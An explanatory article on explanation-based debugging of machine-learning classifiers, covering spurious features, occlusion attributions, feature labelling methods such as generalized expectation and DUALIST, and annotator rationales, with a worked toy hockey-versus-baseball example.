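# Correcting machine-learning models through their explanations: feature labels, annotator rationales and the removal of bad features

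## What it means to correct a model through its explanations

Correcting a machine-learning model through its explanations means showing a person what the model bases its predictions on, letting that person object, and changing the model to address the objection. Most of the early work, from the late 2000s on, dealt with text classifiers, which sort documents such as emails or forum posts into categories. Researchers have since applied the idea to images, medical and scientific data, and language models.

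Models need this kind of correction because they can give right answers for bad reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. But an explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The test posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so the problem didn't show up in the test accuracy.

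*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes an image-recognition contest in which many pictures of horses carried a copyright tag. A classifier learned to identify horses by the tag, and for years neither the organisers nor the entrants noticed. This is usually called "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse of about 1900 that seemed to count but took its answers from the questioner's reactions. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) retells a more worrying case, in which a model for pneumonia patients treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Patients with asthma did have better outcomes in the records, because hospitals had given them better care. Using the model to decide whom to treat first would have put those patients in danger.

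### Features, good and bad

A feature is a property of the input that a model can use, such as a word in a post, a region of a picture or a patient's age. A spurious feature, or bad feature, correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a proper reason for it. What counts as proper depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of land birds and water birds. The water behind a bird is spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but if the task is to classify it by habitat, the water is relevant and the plumage is spurious. No statistic computed from the data can show which task the user wants, so the methods need a person.

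The same survey distinguishes two origins of spurious features. Some correlations exist in the world, such as water birds spending more time near water. Others come from how the data was collected, like the copyright tag. Collecting more data in a better way can remove the tag's predictive advantage, but the correlation between water birds and water will remain.

### The loop

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, reviewed 15 studies of language-processing models and fitted them into one three-step workflow. The system shows a person an explanation of the model. The person inspects it and gives feedback. The developers, or a routine they have written, then use the feedback to update the model. These steps can be done once or repeated. When they are repeated, people tend to fix the most serious faults first and finer ones later. Repeated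 changes can also make the model worse overall, even if each one improves a prediction.

The person giving feedback may be the developer, an end user or an outside expert. For a classifier of medical records, a doctor would be a sensible choice, because developers seldom know enough medicine to object to its explanations. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, describe the same loop with the first two steps merged into a "debugging session", in which the person reviews a batch of predictions before any update.

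An explanation, in this setting, describes to a person either what drove a single prediction (a local explanation) or how the model behaves as a whole (a global explanation). Most of the 15 studies used local explanations, which are easier to produce for a complicated model. However, someone has to read a great many of them and may never see a fault that shows up in only a few predictions. Global explanations take less reading but can be too coarse to reveal smaller faults.

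The commonest kind of local explanation is an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its effect on one prediction.

### A toy classifier

A very small model shows how this works. It sorts posts into hockey and baseball and knows three features, each equal to 1 if present in the post and 0 if absent: the word "puck", the word "inning", and "host", the name of a mail server in the post's header. Suppose that most of the training posts sent through that server came from the hockey group. The model computes

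score = 1.0 · puck − 1.0 · inning + 2.0 · host

and turns the score into a probability:

P(hockey) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

The model labels a post "hockey" when the probability of hockey is above one half. The server's name has twice the weight of either sporting word, so the model gives a post sent through that server a 0.881 probability of being about hockey even if it contains no sporting word.

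To find out what drove a prediction, one can take a feature away and see how far the output moves. This is occlusion, and for a feature *i* of an input *x* the attribution is

attribution of *i* = f(x) − f(x without *i*),

where f is the model's output, here P(hockey). *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the version in use here, which sets one feature at a time to zero. Applied to two posts, it yields:

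| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| True group | baseball | hockey |
| Features present | inning, host | puck, host |
| Score | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| P(hockey) | 0.731 (wrong) | 0.953 (right) |
| P(hockey) without host | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| P(hockey) without the sporting word | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Attribution of host | +0.462 | +0.222 |
| Attribution of the sporting word | −0.150 | +0.072 |

The model misclassifies post A because the server name outweighs the word "inning". It classifies post B correctly, but the server name contributes about three times as much to that result as the word "puck", so a person who knows hockey would agree with the answer but not with the reason for it.

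Occlusion requires only the ability to run the model, and it applies directly to larger models. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) erased words from the input of neural networks and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 existing explanation methods also work by removing features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the effect.

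Those choices change the numbers, even in the toy. Measured on the score instead of the probability, host and puck in post B contribute 2.0 and 1.0, a ratio of two to one instead of three to one. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.453, while their separate attributions add up to only 0.293, because the curve flattens near 1 and either feature alone is enough to keep the probability high. Removal can also be ambiguous. A word is either present or absent, but blanking a patch of a photograph creates a picture unlike any in the training data, and the model's response to it may mean little. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A person about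 to correct a model might therefore have seen a different feature at the top of the list if they had used a different method.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) contrasts occlusion, which examines one trained model, with a procedure that leaves a feature out, trains a new model and compares performance. An occlusion value does not predict how the new model would perform. If a feature scores high on occlusion but low on retraining, the original model relies on it heavily, but a new model could do nearly as well without it. The feature can then be removed with little loss of performance.

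### Why a corrected label is not enough

People usually teach a classifier by supplying labels, which helps somewhat with post A. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, distinguish three situations. If the prediction and its explanation are both right, the user has nothing to add. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, as with post B, the user has no label to correct and needs a way to correct the explanation.

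A logistic regression like the toy model learns from an example by changing the weight of each feature present by a step size times (*y* − P), where *y* is 1 for hockey and 0 for baseball. With a step size of 1, the label "baseball" on post A lowers the weights of both "inning" and "host" by 0.731. The host weight falls from 2.0 to 1.269 and P(hockey) for the post falls to 0.386, which corrects the prediction, but more than half of the bad weight remains. Confirming the label "hockey" on post B raises the weights of "puck" and "host" by 0.047 each, so the model relies slightly more on the mail server after the user agrees with its answer.

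So labels can reduce a model's reliance on a spurious feature only through examples where the feature points to the wrong label. The fault is also easiest to measure on these examples. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding spurious features in text classifiers, collects the training examples that contain a suspect cue but whose true label contradicts it, and checks whether the model predicts the cue's usual label more often on them than when the cue is absent. Post A belongs to that group, but only about 1% of the newsgroup posts containing "Posting" would.

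In some data sets, no example distinguishes between two rules that both predict the label. Ross and colleagues built one from tiny coloured images. In one class, the four corners always had the same colour and the three top-middle pixels always had different colours; in the other class, neither was true. Either rule gives perfect accuracy, so no number of labels from that data could favour one over the other. Their network learned the corner rule every time they retrained it from a new random start, and learned the other rule only when they marked the corners as irrelevant.

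Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) give the everyday example of an email sorter in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*. A user can tell the sorter that a colleague's message about baseball is personal and not work, but can't directly control which words the sorter relies on that way. Giving feedback on the words themselves lets the user do so.

### Three places where a method can depend on the model

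A method is model-agnostic if it works for any kind of model, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs and, at most, the ability to retrain it. Papers often call a whole method model-agnostic, even though this may be true of only some steps of the loop.

Occlusion and LIME can both produce explanations for any model. LIME, which Ribeiro and his co-authors used on the newsgroup posts, fits a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour around a single input. Gradient methods compute the rate at which the output changes with each input. They are faster, but they require inputs that can vary continuously and a differentiable model, such as a neural network, so they cannot explain a random forest.

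"The mail server should not count" is a statement about posts, and it keeps its meaning whatever classifier the developers choose. Other feedback is tied to a particular model, because some systems ask people to adjust the model's own parts. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe one system in which users drag the bars of a chart to adjust the parameters of a simple word-counting classifier, and another in which users switch off units inside a neural network after seeing the words that characterise each unit. An instruction to switch off a certain unit no longer applies once somebody replaces the network.

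The update is the hardest step to make work across different kinds of model. Developers can adjust the parameters directly, change the training data, or alter the training process. Changing the data works for any model that they can retrain. Adjusting the parameters directly is quick and needs no retraining, but a person must be able to understand the parameters. All four of the surveyed studies that used this method worked with naive Bayes, a classifier that keeps a separate weight for each word and class. Altering the training process works for more models than direct adjustment but fewer than changing the data. For instance, the penalty that Ross and colleagues used to steer their network away from the corners works only on differentiable models.

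### The problem as posed in 2016

The question of how much a user can say to an arbitrary model comes from a short position paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which argued against using only models simple enough to read. A short list of rules can't accurately sort sentences by sentiment, for example, because the task takes a large vocabulary and a grasp of how words combine. If the explanation is separate from the model, developers can use the most accurate model, fit the explanation to its audience, and explain in words a model that computes with something else. They can also compare two rival models in the same terms and replace one with the other without retraining the users.

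They also listed three drawbacks of this approach. Local explanations of a flexible model can contradict one another, because the model may use a feature differently depending on the other features. Some legal or ethical settings may require an exact explanation, which an approximation cannot provide. It is also harder to act on an explanation of a closed model than on one of a transparent model, which has parts that a user's feedback can change.

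On this last difficulty, the paper named two forms of feedback that explanations should support. In feature labelling, a person says which class a feature indicates regardless of the example, for instance that "puck" indicates hockey. An annotator rationale is the part of a particular example that a person marks as the evidence for its label, such as the word "puck" in post B. The paper reported success only with a more basic form of feedback, the removal of bad features that people had spotted in explanations. It called stronger kinds of feedback "a challenging research direction", especially for methods meant to stay model-agnostic.

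Removing "host" from the toy model corrects post A, lowering its probability of hockey to 0.269. Post B is still classified correctly, at 0.731, now based only on "puck". But a post that mentions only a goalie would score 0, a probability of one half, because the model has no weight for "goalie". Deleting features wouldn't help, whereas the feature label "goalie means hockey" would. A user could add that weight directly to a transparent model, but would need another way to add the knowledge to a closed one. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni still listed this as an open problem five years later, noting that it is easier to confirm or remove what a model has learned than to add something new.

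Correcting a model is harder when a word's effect depends on its context. The position paper gives the example of a neural network that classifies the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. Both "not" and "bad" receive positive weight, because only their combination produces the prediction. A user who labelled "bad" as a negative word would be right about most sentences but wrong about this one, and a faithful update would have to account for both.

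Recent systems let people make much more detailed corrections, but usually work with fewer kinds of model. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets people rewrite a model's reasoning as a decision tree, a branching set of if-then rules. In a study with 43 participants, those who could edit the rules understood the model better, and brought it closer to their own knowledge, than those who could only read them. After an edit, the system converts the tree into an equivalent neural network and trains it further. This works because the network is a type that can be structured as a tree, so someone using a random forest would have to replace their model to benefit.

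## Labelling features

Training a model with feature labels, such as "goalie means hockey", takes three steps. First, the system picks candidate features, usually words, from a collection of unlabelled documents. Next, a person says which class each word indicates, or discards words such as "the" that indicate none. Finally, a training routine uses the answers to update the model. Ordinary training routines learn from labelled documents, so this last step requires a way to learn from labelled words.

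Some early methods converted word labels into labelled documents for training. They either built artificial documents that contained only labelled words, or assigned a class to each unlabelled document by a vote among its labelled words. Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, instead used the word labels to constrain the model's predictions directly.

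### Generalized expectation criteria

A generalized expectation criterion is a term in a training objective that scores an average of the model's predictions. For feature labels, this is the average over all unlabelled documents that contain the labelled word. The label "inning means baseball" becomes the claim that about 90% of the posts containing "inning" are about baseball.

The 90% comes from the reference distribution, the target for the model's average. If a person labels a feature with *n* of *L* possible classes, each of those classes gets a probability of 0.9/*n*, and each of the others gets 0.1/(*L* − *n*). Druck and colleagues took this rule of thumb from earlier work. They doubted that users could estimate the percentages accurately, so they didn't ask for them.

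The model's average prediction for class *y*, given feature *k*, is

p̃(y | k) = (1/C_k) · Σ p(y | x),

where the sum runs over the C_k unlabelled documents *x* that contain the feature. The distance between the target p̂ and this average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D_k = Σ_y p̂(y | k) · log [ p̂(y | k) / p̃(y | k) ],

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise

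O = − Σ_k D_k − Σ_j θ_j² / (2σ²).

The first sum covers the labelled features and the second covers every weight in the model.

The second sum is the regulariser, a penalty on large weights. Without it, the problem would have many equally good solutions, because a text classifier has thousands of weights and a user labels a few dozen words. The penalty grows with the square of a weight, so two weights of 1 incur half the penalty of a single weight of 2. Training therefore tends to spread weight across words that occur together. If "goal" often appears in posts with "puck", giving both words a moderate weight satisfies the label on "puck" with the smallest penalty, although nobody has labelled "goal".

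The constraint applies to the group as a whole, not to each document in it. Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, contrast this with an older method that pulls every prediction towards the target. They point out that a model taught the overall class proportions by the older method would always choose the most common class if it matched those proportions exactly on every document.

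### One labelled word in the toy classifier

Suppose that a user labels "inning" as a baseball word, that half of the posts containing "inning" came through the mail server, and that none of them contain "puck". The toy classifier gives the posts with "host" a 0.269 probability of baseball and the others 0.731. Its average is 0.5, the target is 0.9, and the divergence is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats,

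the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

To lower the divergence, training needs its slope with respect to each weight. With two classes, the slope for feature *j* is

(0.9/q − 0.1/(1 − q)) · average of [ x_j · P · (1 − P) ],

where *q* is the model's average probability of baseball, P is the probability of hockey for one post, and x_j is 1 if the post contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The average runs over the posts with "inning". Here the first factor is 1.6, and P · (1 − P) is 0.197 for every post. "Inning" occurs in all of them, which gives a slope of 0.315. "Host" occurs in half, which gives 0.157.

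One downhill step of size 1 moves the weight of "inning" from −1.0 to −1.315 and the weight of "host" from 2.0 to 1.843. The average probability of baseball rises to 0.580, and the divergence falls to 0.252. Although the user never mentioned the mail server, the weight of "host" falls because the word occurs in posts whose predictions have to move towards baseball.

This side effect is useful, but it depends entirely on which words occur together. If training continues to the minimum of the divergence plus the regulariser, with σ = 1, the weights settle at about −0.31 for "inning" and −0.15 for "host". The server's name is then weak evidence of baseball, which is no more sensible than the original fault.

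Other labels may not correct the fault. Suppose that 80% of the posts with "puck" came through the server. The toy model's average probability of hockey for these posts is already 0.908, so the label "puck means hockey" changes almost nothing, even though the model reaches that average mostly by relying on "host". *Reducing Annotation Effort using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (Druck, Mann and McCallum, 2007), an earlier draft of the method, proves more generally that once the model's average matches the target exactly, the slope is zero for every weight, whichever features produced the match.

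The user also cannot get rid of "host" by labelling it as half hockey and half baseball. The model would then be trained as if half of the server's posts were about baseball, which is false, and training would make good predictions worse to bring their average to an even split. Feature labels let a user specify what a word indicates, but not that the model should ignore a real correlation.

### How much time feature labels save

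Druck and colleagues timed three people on three tasks: telling posts about IBM computers from posts about Macs, medicine from space, and baseball from hockey. For each task, a person labelled up to 100 words and then up to 100 documents, and could discard any that seemed unclear. The words came first so that anything people learned from labelling them would help with the documents. Document labelling had another advantage, because the system kept choosing the document the current model was least certain about, while the list of words stayed fixed.

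On the task of telling IBM documents from Mac documents, one minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy, compared with 77% from ten minutes of labelling documents. All three people labelled the same five words on this task: "hp", "dos" and "ibm" for IBM, and "apple" and "mac" for Mac. Across all the tasks, labelling a word was 3.7 times faster than labelling a document.

The advantage was largest early on. By the end, the models trained on words were only one percentage point more accurate on average. Some of the early gap also reflects the weakness of the method that learned from labelled documents, whose accuracy jumped sharply from one half-minute to the next. The comparison also involved only three people, one of whom had more trouble than the others picking useful words, probably from not knowing the subjects well enough.

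A larger set of simulated experiments supports the basic finding. The simulated annotator knew the true classes and labelled only the most informative words. With 50 labelled words, the method reached an F1 score of 0.954 at telling baseball from hockey (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A comparison method that learned from labelled documents needed 200 of them to do as well. The unlabelled words also helped, since restricting the model to the labelled words lowered its score on the full set of 20 newsgroups from 0.704 to 0.643.

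### Choosing which words to ask about

Most words aren't worth asking an annotator about. In those experiments the researchers also tried a more realistic way of finding candidates, which grouped the words of the unlabelled posts into topics and took the most prominent words from each. For baseball against hockey, this produced 50 candidates, of which the simulated annotator accepted about 11, so a person would have spent most of the session discarding words.

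The alternative is active learning, in which the system uses its current model to decide what to ask next. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, combined questions about documents and words. In each round, the user labels the document about which the classifier is least certain, then marks which of ten words would help to tell the classes apart. The system picks the ten words by information gain, which measures how much the presence or absence of a word reveals about the class. It then multiplies the counts of the marked words by 10. This gives them more influence on the classifier, a support vector machine, which separates two classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin. The user doesn't say which class a word indicates, because the classifier learns this from the labelled documents.

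To test whether people can identify informative words, Raghavan and colleagues showed eight participants some of the 20 most informative words for a task, mixed with much less informative ones. Participants took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to judge a document. They found 65% of the informative words, compared with 38% for a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents. One participant kept confusing news about company earnings with news about acquisitions, but she still marked 14 of the 20 informative words for the earnings task, and her choices sped up learning.

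The researchers then replayed these judgments in simulated training sessions. The judgments helped most when a few names were enough to identify a topic. News about Hurricane Mitch shares most of its vocabulary with news about other hurricanes, and for this topic the judgments raised the F1 score after seven labelled documents from 0.04 to 0.60. After about ten rounds, further questions about words added little. However, the informative words in the test came from a ranking based on the fully labelled collection, so a user starting with no labelled documents might see a poorer selection.

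Druck, Settles and McCallum (2009), in *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, looked for a better rule for choosing the words. They worked on a harder kind of task, in which the model labels every word in a text, for instance marking which parts of an apartment advertisement give the rent or the neighbourhood. After each round the system retrains the model by generalized expectation and scores every unlabelled feature by

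log(C_k) · (average uncertainty of the model where feature *k* occurs),

where C_k is the number of occurrences. The logarithm is a compromise. Take a word with 1,000 occurrences and an average uncertainty of 0.3, and another with 10 occurrences and an average of 0.6. Total uncertainty would favour the common word by 300 to 6, and average uncertainty would favour the rare one by two to one. The compromise gives 2.07 to 1.38, so the common word still comes first but no longer swamps everything else.

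In simulations of ten minutes of work, allowing 4 seconds to label a feature and 2 to skip one, this rule led to 74.6% accuracy on the advertisements. Asking about the most frequent features gave 71.6%, and asking about random features gave 64.8%. Labelling whole advertisements gave 57.9% at best. Choosing features similar to those already labelled gave only 65.9%, because people can usually answer such questions but their answers add little new information.

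Three people then tried the real system, and all got better models by labelling features than by labelling whole texts. Two did better still with a grid that grouped related words, which let them label several at a glance. But the model took four to six minutes to retrain after every two minutes of labelling, which is too slow for interactive use.

### DUALIST

*Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) describes a faster system called DUALIST. Its screen shows documents on the left and, on the right, one column of candidate words for each class. An annotator can go down the baseball column clicking "pitcher" and "bases", and can type in words that the system hasn't suggested.

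The speed comes from using naive Bayes, which estimates how often each word occurs in each class by counting. The estimate is

P(word | class) = (m + count of the word in that class) / (a normalising total),

where *m* is a number of imaginary occurrences, normally 1, that keeps unseen words from having a probability of zero. When a user labels a word with a class, DUALIST raises *m* for that word and class to 51. If "goalie" has not yet occurred in any labelled post, its label gives it 51 imaginary occurrences in hockey and 1 in baseball. As long as the two normalising totals are similar, each "goalie" in a new post then multiplies the odds of hockey by about 51.

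DUALIST also learns from unlabelled documents. It first builds a classifier from the word labels alone and uses it to estimate the class of every unlabelled document. Then it counts the words again, giving these documents a tenth of the weight of those a person has labelled. This lets it associate unlabelled words with classes, as generalized expectation also does. With ten well-chosen words per class, training took at most a tenth of a second, and the classifier reached 96.9% accuracy in telling baseball documents from hockey documents.

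Settles also ran generalized expectation on the same words and got 49.9%, no better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the 2008 experiments, in which the method scored 0.915 from about 11 labelled words. The implementation or its settings may have been at fault, so the comparison is weak evidence that naive Bayes learns more from a few labels. The difference in speed is more convincing. On the full set of 20 newsgroups, naive Bayes took 7 seconds and generalized expectation took more than 5 minutes.

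Five members of Settles's research group used DUALIST on three collections, for six minutes at a time. In 13 of the 15 trials, the version that asked about both words and documents learned clearly faster than the versions that asked only about documents. Labelling took 3.2 seconds on average for a word and 10.8 for a document. People labelled mostly words for the first three minutes and then turned to documents, apparently because they had run out of obvious words. Labelling more words might have lowered accuracy. When Settles forced a simulated annotator to label 100 words on a collection of news articles, accuracy fell because the labelled words now included poor indicators, such as "south" for company acquisitions.

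### Changing the weights inside an explanation

In DUALIST, people answer questions about words without seeing why the model classified a document as it did. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) let users label features in the explanation itself. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program that sorts messages into folders. For each message, it shows the words that influenced the prediction, with more important words in larger type, and the effect of the folders' sizes. Another panel shows a pair of bars for each word the classifier uses, with one bar per folder. Users can add or remove words, or drag a bar to change how strongly a word counts. The predictions update immediately, arrows mark what went up or down, and users can undo any change.

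EluciDebug also uses naive Bayes, and dragging a bar changes the number of imaginary occurrences. Kulesza and colleagues noticed that fifty imaginary occurrences outweigh five real ones but hardly matter after the user has labelled enough messages to supply 5,000. EluciDebug therefore recalculates the imaginary count whenever the real count changes, keeping the ratio between them constant so that the user's correction doesn't weaken as the training data grows.

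The study had 77 participants, none with more than an introductory course in programming. They had 30 minutes to improve a classifier of hockey and baseball messages that was initially trained on ten labelled examples, and they could use 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

On average, people in the explanation group removed 7.4 of the classifier's 10 starting words and added 34.5 of their own. They labelled 47 messages each, compared with 182 in the other group. Their classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.85, while the other group's reached 0.77. People in the explanation group also gave better accounts of how the classifier worked.

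The comparison was slightly uneven, though, because the classifier in the second group could use only ten words at a time, while people in the first group ended with about 36. When the researchers retrained every classifier on all the words in the messages its user had labelled, the order reversed, with scores of 0.94 for the people who had only labelled messages and 0.87 for the EluciDebug users. With an equal number of user actions, EluciDebug users were never behind. So feature labels were the more efficient feedback, but many labelled messages and a full vocabulary produced the best classifier. The mere presence of the word panel may have discouraged people from labelling messages, and three of the EluciDebug users labelled none.

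### Where feature labels fail

People may not recognise what a word indicates when they see it on its own. In the study by Raghavan and colleagues, "ct" was a strong sign of news about earnings, but one participant rejected it and only realised when reading the documents that it stood for "cents". Showing each word in a few example sentences would help.

It would not help with a word that has several uses. In one of the two unsuccessful DUALIST trials, which involved university web pages, the user labelled "instructor" as a sign of a course page, although the word also occurs on faculty members' pages. Because 71% of this user's word labels were for the course class, the classifier assigned too many pages to that class. DUALIST lets users give one word several labels, but this only makes the word less informative, without specifying when each meaning applies.

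Generalized expectation handles such exceptions better because its target is an average. The label "bad means negative" allows a tenth of the sentences containing "bad" to be positive, and "This is not bad." could be one of them. But the label doesn't identify the exceptions, and a model with one weight per word couldn't single them out anyway. Treating short phrases as features, as Raghavan and colleagues did, would let a user label "not bad" separately. This works for common phrases, but a user can't list every combination that changes a word's meaning.

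Images pose a more basic difficulty. The word "puck" is the same feature in every post, but the pixel in row 40, column 12 may show part of a horse in one photograph and sky in the next, so no class label for that pixel would make sense. Teso and Kersting acknowledge that not every problem can be explained in terms of elementary components such as words or objects. For photographs, a person can instead mark the evidence in each picture (an annotator rationale) or label a concept that a network has formed internally.

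These methods also limit the choice of model. DUALIST and EluciDebug rely on a classifier that keeps a count for every word, and Kulesza and colleagues left open whether other models would suit their approach. Generalized expectation constrains only the predictions, so it doesn't need readable weights, but it does need a differentiable model, which rules out random forests. Multiplying the counts of important words affects a support vector machine but not a decision tree, which splits each feature at a threshold and would make the same splits after the multiplication.

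The old voting method has no such restriction. The labelled words vote on the class of each unlabelled document, and any classifier can then learn from the result. Druck and colleagues compared this method with generalized expectation, using the more realistic lists of candidate words. The two tied on IBM vs. Mac (0.817), but voting scored lower on baseball vs. hockey (0.840 vs. 0.915) and on the full set of newsgroups (0.514 vs. 0.667). So a user could already give feature labels to any text classifier in 2008, usually with some loss of accuracy.

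## Collecting annotator rationales and training on them

Annotator rationales let people judge words in context instead of on a list. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) introduced the method with film reviews. Annotators decided whether each review recommended the film and highlighted the phrases that supported their decision.

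The annotator doesn't need to know which features the classifier uses. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, give the example "Apple shares up 3%". The word "Apple" can trigger several features, such as the exact string, its lower-case form and its part of speech. An annotator can highlight the word without choosing among them, and other researchers can later use the same highlights to train a different classifier.

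### What annotators mark, and how far they agree

Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to mark the words and phrases that most strongly recommended seeing the film or, in a negative review, avoiding it. Their examples included "the romance was enchanting" and "don't go see this movie". Annotators had to mark enough to support the label convincingly, but they didn't have to find every such phrase and could skim passages such as plot summaries.

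Two of the paper's authors and two paid students took part in a timing study. For three of the four, labelling a review and marking its rationales took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as labelling alone. For the other, who was the quickest at labelling, it took 4.5 times as long. Each marked an average of 5 to 11 phrases per review. Doing both jobs at once was faster than doing them separately, because a reader has to find some of the evidence anyway to choose the label.

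The annotators differed more in how much they marked than in what they took for evidence. Of the phrases marked by the annotator who marked the fewest, 91% overlapped with a phrase marked by at least one other person. For the annotator who marked the most, the figure was 76%. Occasionally two people used the same passage to support opposite labels. For example, one took "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as praise and another as criticism.

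Annotators agree less on harder material. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, had three annotators mark the words in Wikipedia passages that supported or refuted claims about climate change. Their agreement averaged 0.36 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One claim, that the polar bear population has been growing, names no period or place, so the annotators couldn't always tell whether a passage applied to it. Annotators also disagree about hate speech. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.49 on the rationales for 20,000 English posts and 0.62 for 7,000 Portuguese comments, using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 and 0 mean the same as for kappa. A training method therefore has to work with marks that are incomplete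 and sometimes disputed.

### Contrast examples

Zaidan and colleagues turned each rationale into a contrast example, a copy of the review with that one phrase deleted. A classifier that relies on the right evidence should be less sure of the label once part of the evidence has gone. They built this expectation into a support vector machine, which computes a score w·x from the features *x* and their weights *w*. With *y* equal to +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, ordinary training asks that y(w·x) be at least 1 for every example. The new constraint is

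y · (w·x − w·v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ),

where *v* is the contrast example and μ is the margin by which the original must score higher. The slack ξ, which is never negative, lets an example fall short of the margin at a cost. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C · (slack on the reviews) + C_contrast · (slack on the contrasts),

so C_contrast sets how much the rationales count. The constraint doesn't say which class the contrast example belongs to. A review with seven phrases of praise is still positive after losing one.

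Dividing the constraint by μ gives it the same form as the ordinary constraint, with (x − v)/μ in place of the example. The researchers could therefore add these scaled differences to the training set as artificial examples and run standard software. This method requires a linear model, in which the score of a difference equals the difference between the scores, so it doesn't work for a decision tree.

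In the toy classifier, post B contains "puck" and "host" and scores 3.0. Suppose a user marks "puck" as the rationale. Masking it lowers the score to 2.0, and the difference of 1.0 is the weight of "puck". Because "host" is in both the original and the masked copy, its weight cancels out, and the constraint requires only that the weight of "puck" be at least μ. If μ is 1, the toy model already satisfies the constraint, although "host" has twice the weight of "puck". If μ is 1.5, training has to raise the weight of "puck", but the constraint does not directly affect the weight of "host".

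The contrast constraint can still affect "host" indirectly, through the penalty on large weights. A support vector machine trained on post B alone would reach the required score of 1 with the smallest penalty by giving each word a weight of 0.5. With the contrast constraint and μ = 1, "puck" gets a weight of 1 and "host" gets 0, since any weight on "host" would now add to the penalty without being needed to reach the score. But a real collection also contains posts that came through the server and include no marked words. "Host" still helps the classifier with these posts, so it will regain some of its weight.

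For the main experiment, one author marked rationales in 1,800 reviews. The features recorded only whether each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks was present. With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. The test set had only 200 reviews, so the gain, averaged over nine overlapping training sets, was about seven more reviews classified correctly.

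Annotators can provide most of this benefit with less work. When only half of the 1,600 reviews had rationales, accuracy was 91.7%. With 800 training reviews, 400 of them with rationales, accuracy was 89.2%, higher than with 1,600 labels alone. If marking rationales doubles the time per review, those 800 reviews take as long to annotate as 1,200 with labels alone.

Accuracy fell below the baseline when the researchers deleted the rationales from the training reviews, and it fell further when they kept only the rationales. A method that discarded all the unmarked text would therefore have lost useful evidence along with any bad features.

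### Modelling how an annotator chooses

Contrast examples, like occlusion, are harder to make for images because removing one feature can introduce others. For example, the crossing of the lines distinguishes an 8 from a 0, but painting over it would create new shapes that the classifier could respond to.

Zaidan and Eisner avoided masking by treating the highlights as something to predict. Their method learns the weights θ of a classifier together with a second set of weights φ, which describes the annotator's habits. Leaving out the penalties on large weights, it maximises

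Σ log p(y | x, θ) + C · Σ log p(r | x, y, θ, φ),

where *r* records for each word whether the annotator highlighted it. The first sum rewards correct labels. The second rewards correct predictions of the highlights and depends on θ as well as φ, so training can improve it by giving more weight to the words that people mark as evidence.

Annotators also highlight words that carry no evidence, because they tend to mark whole phrases. The weights in φ capture this habit by describing how long highlights usually are and whether they end at punctuation or a grammatical boundary. If someone marks "one of the most exciting films", these weights can explain why "of" and "the" were included. φ has no weights for particular words, so the model can explain the highlighting of "great" only by raising that word's weight in θ. If φ had such weights, the model could predict the highlights well without changing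 the classifier. In the trained model, "succeeds" had a weight of 0.13, which made the odds of an annotator highlighting it in a positive review about seven times those for a neutral word.

The factor C was essential because a hundred reviews supply 100 labels but about 74,000 decisions on whether to highlight a word. Without C, training fitted the highlights at the expense of the labels, and accuracy fell. C was typically between 1/300 and 1/50.

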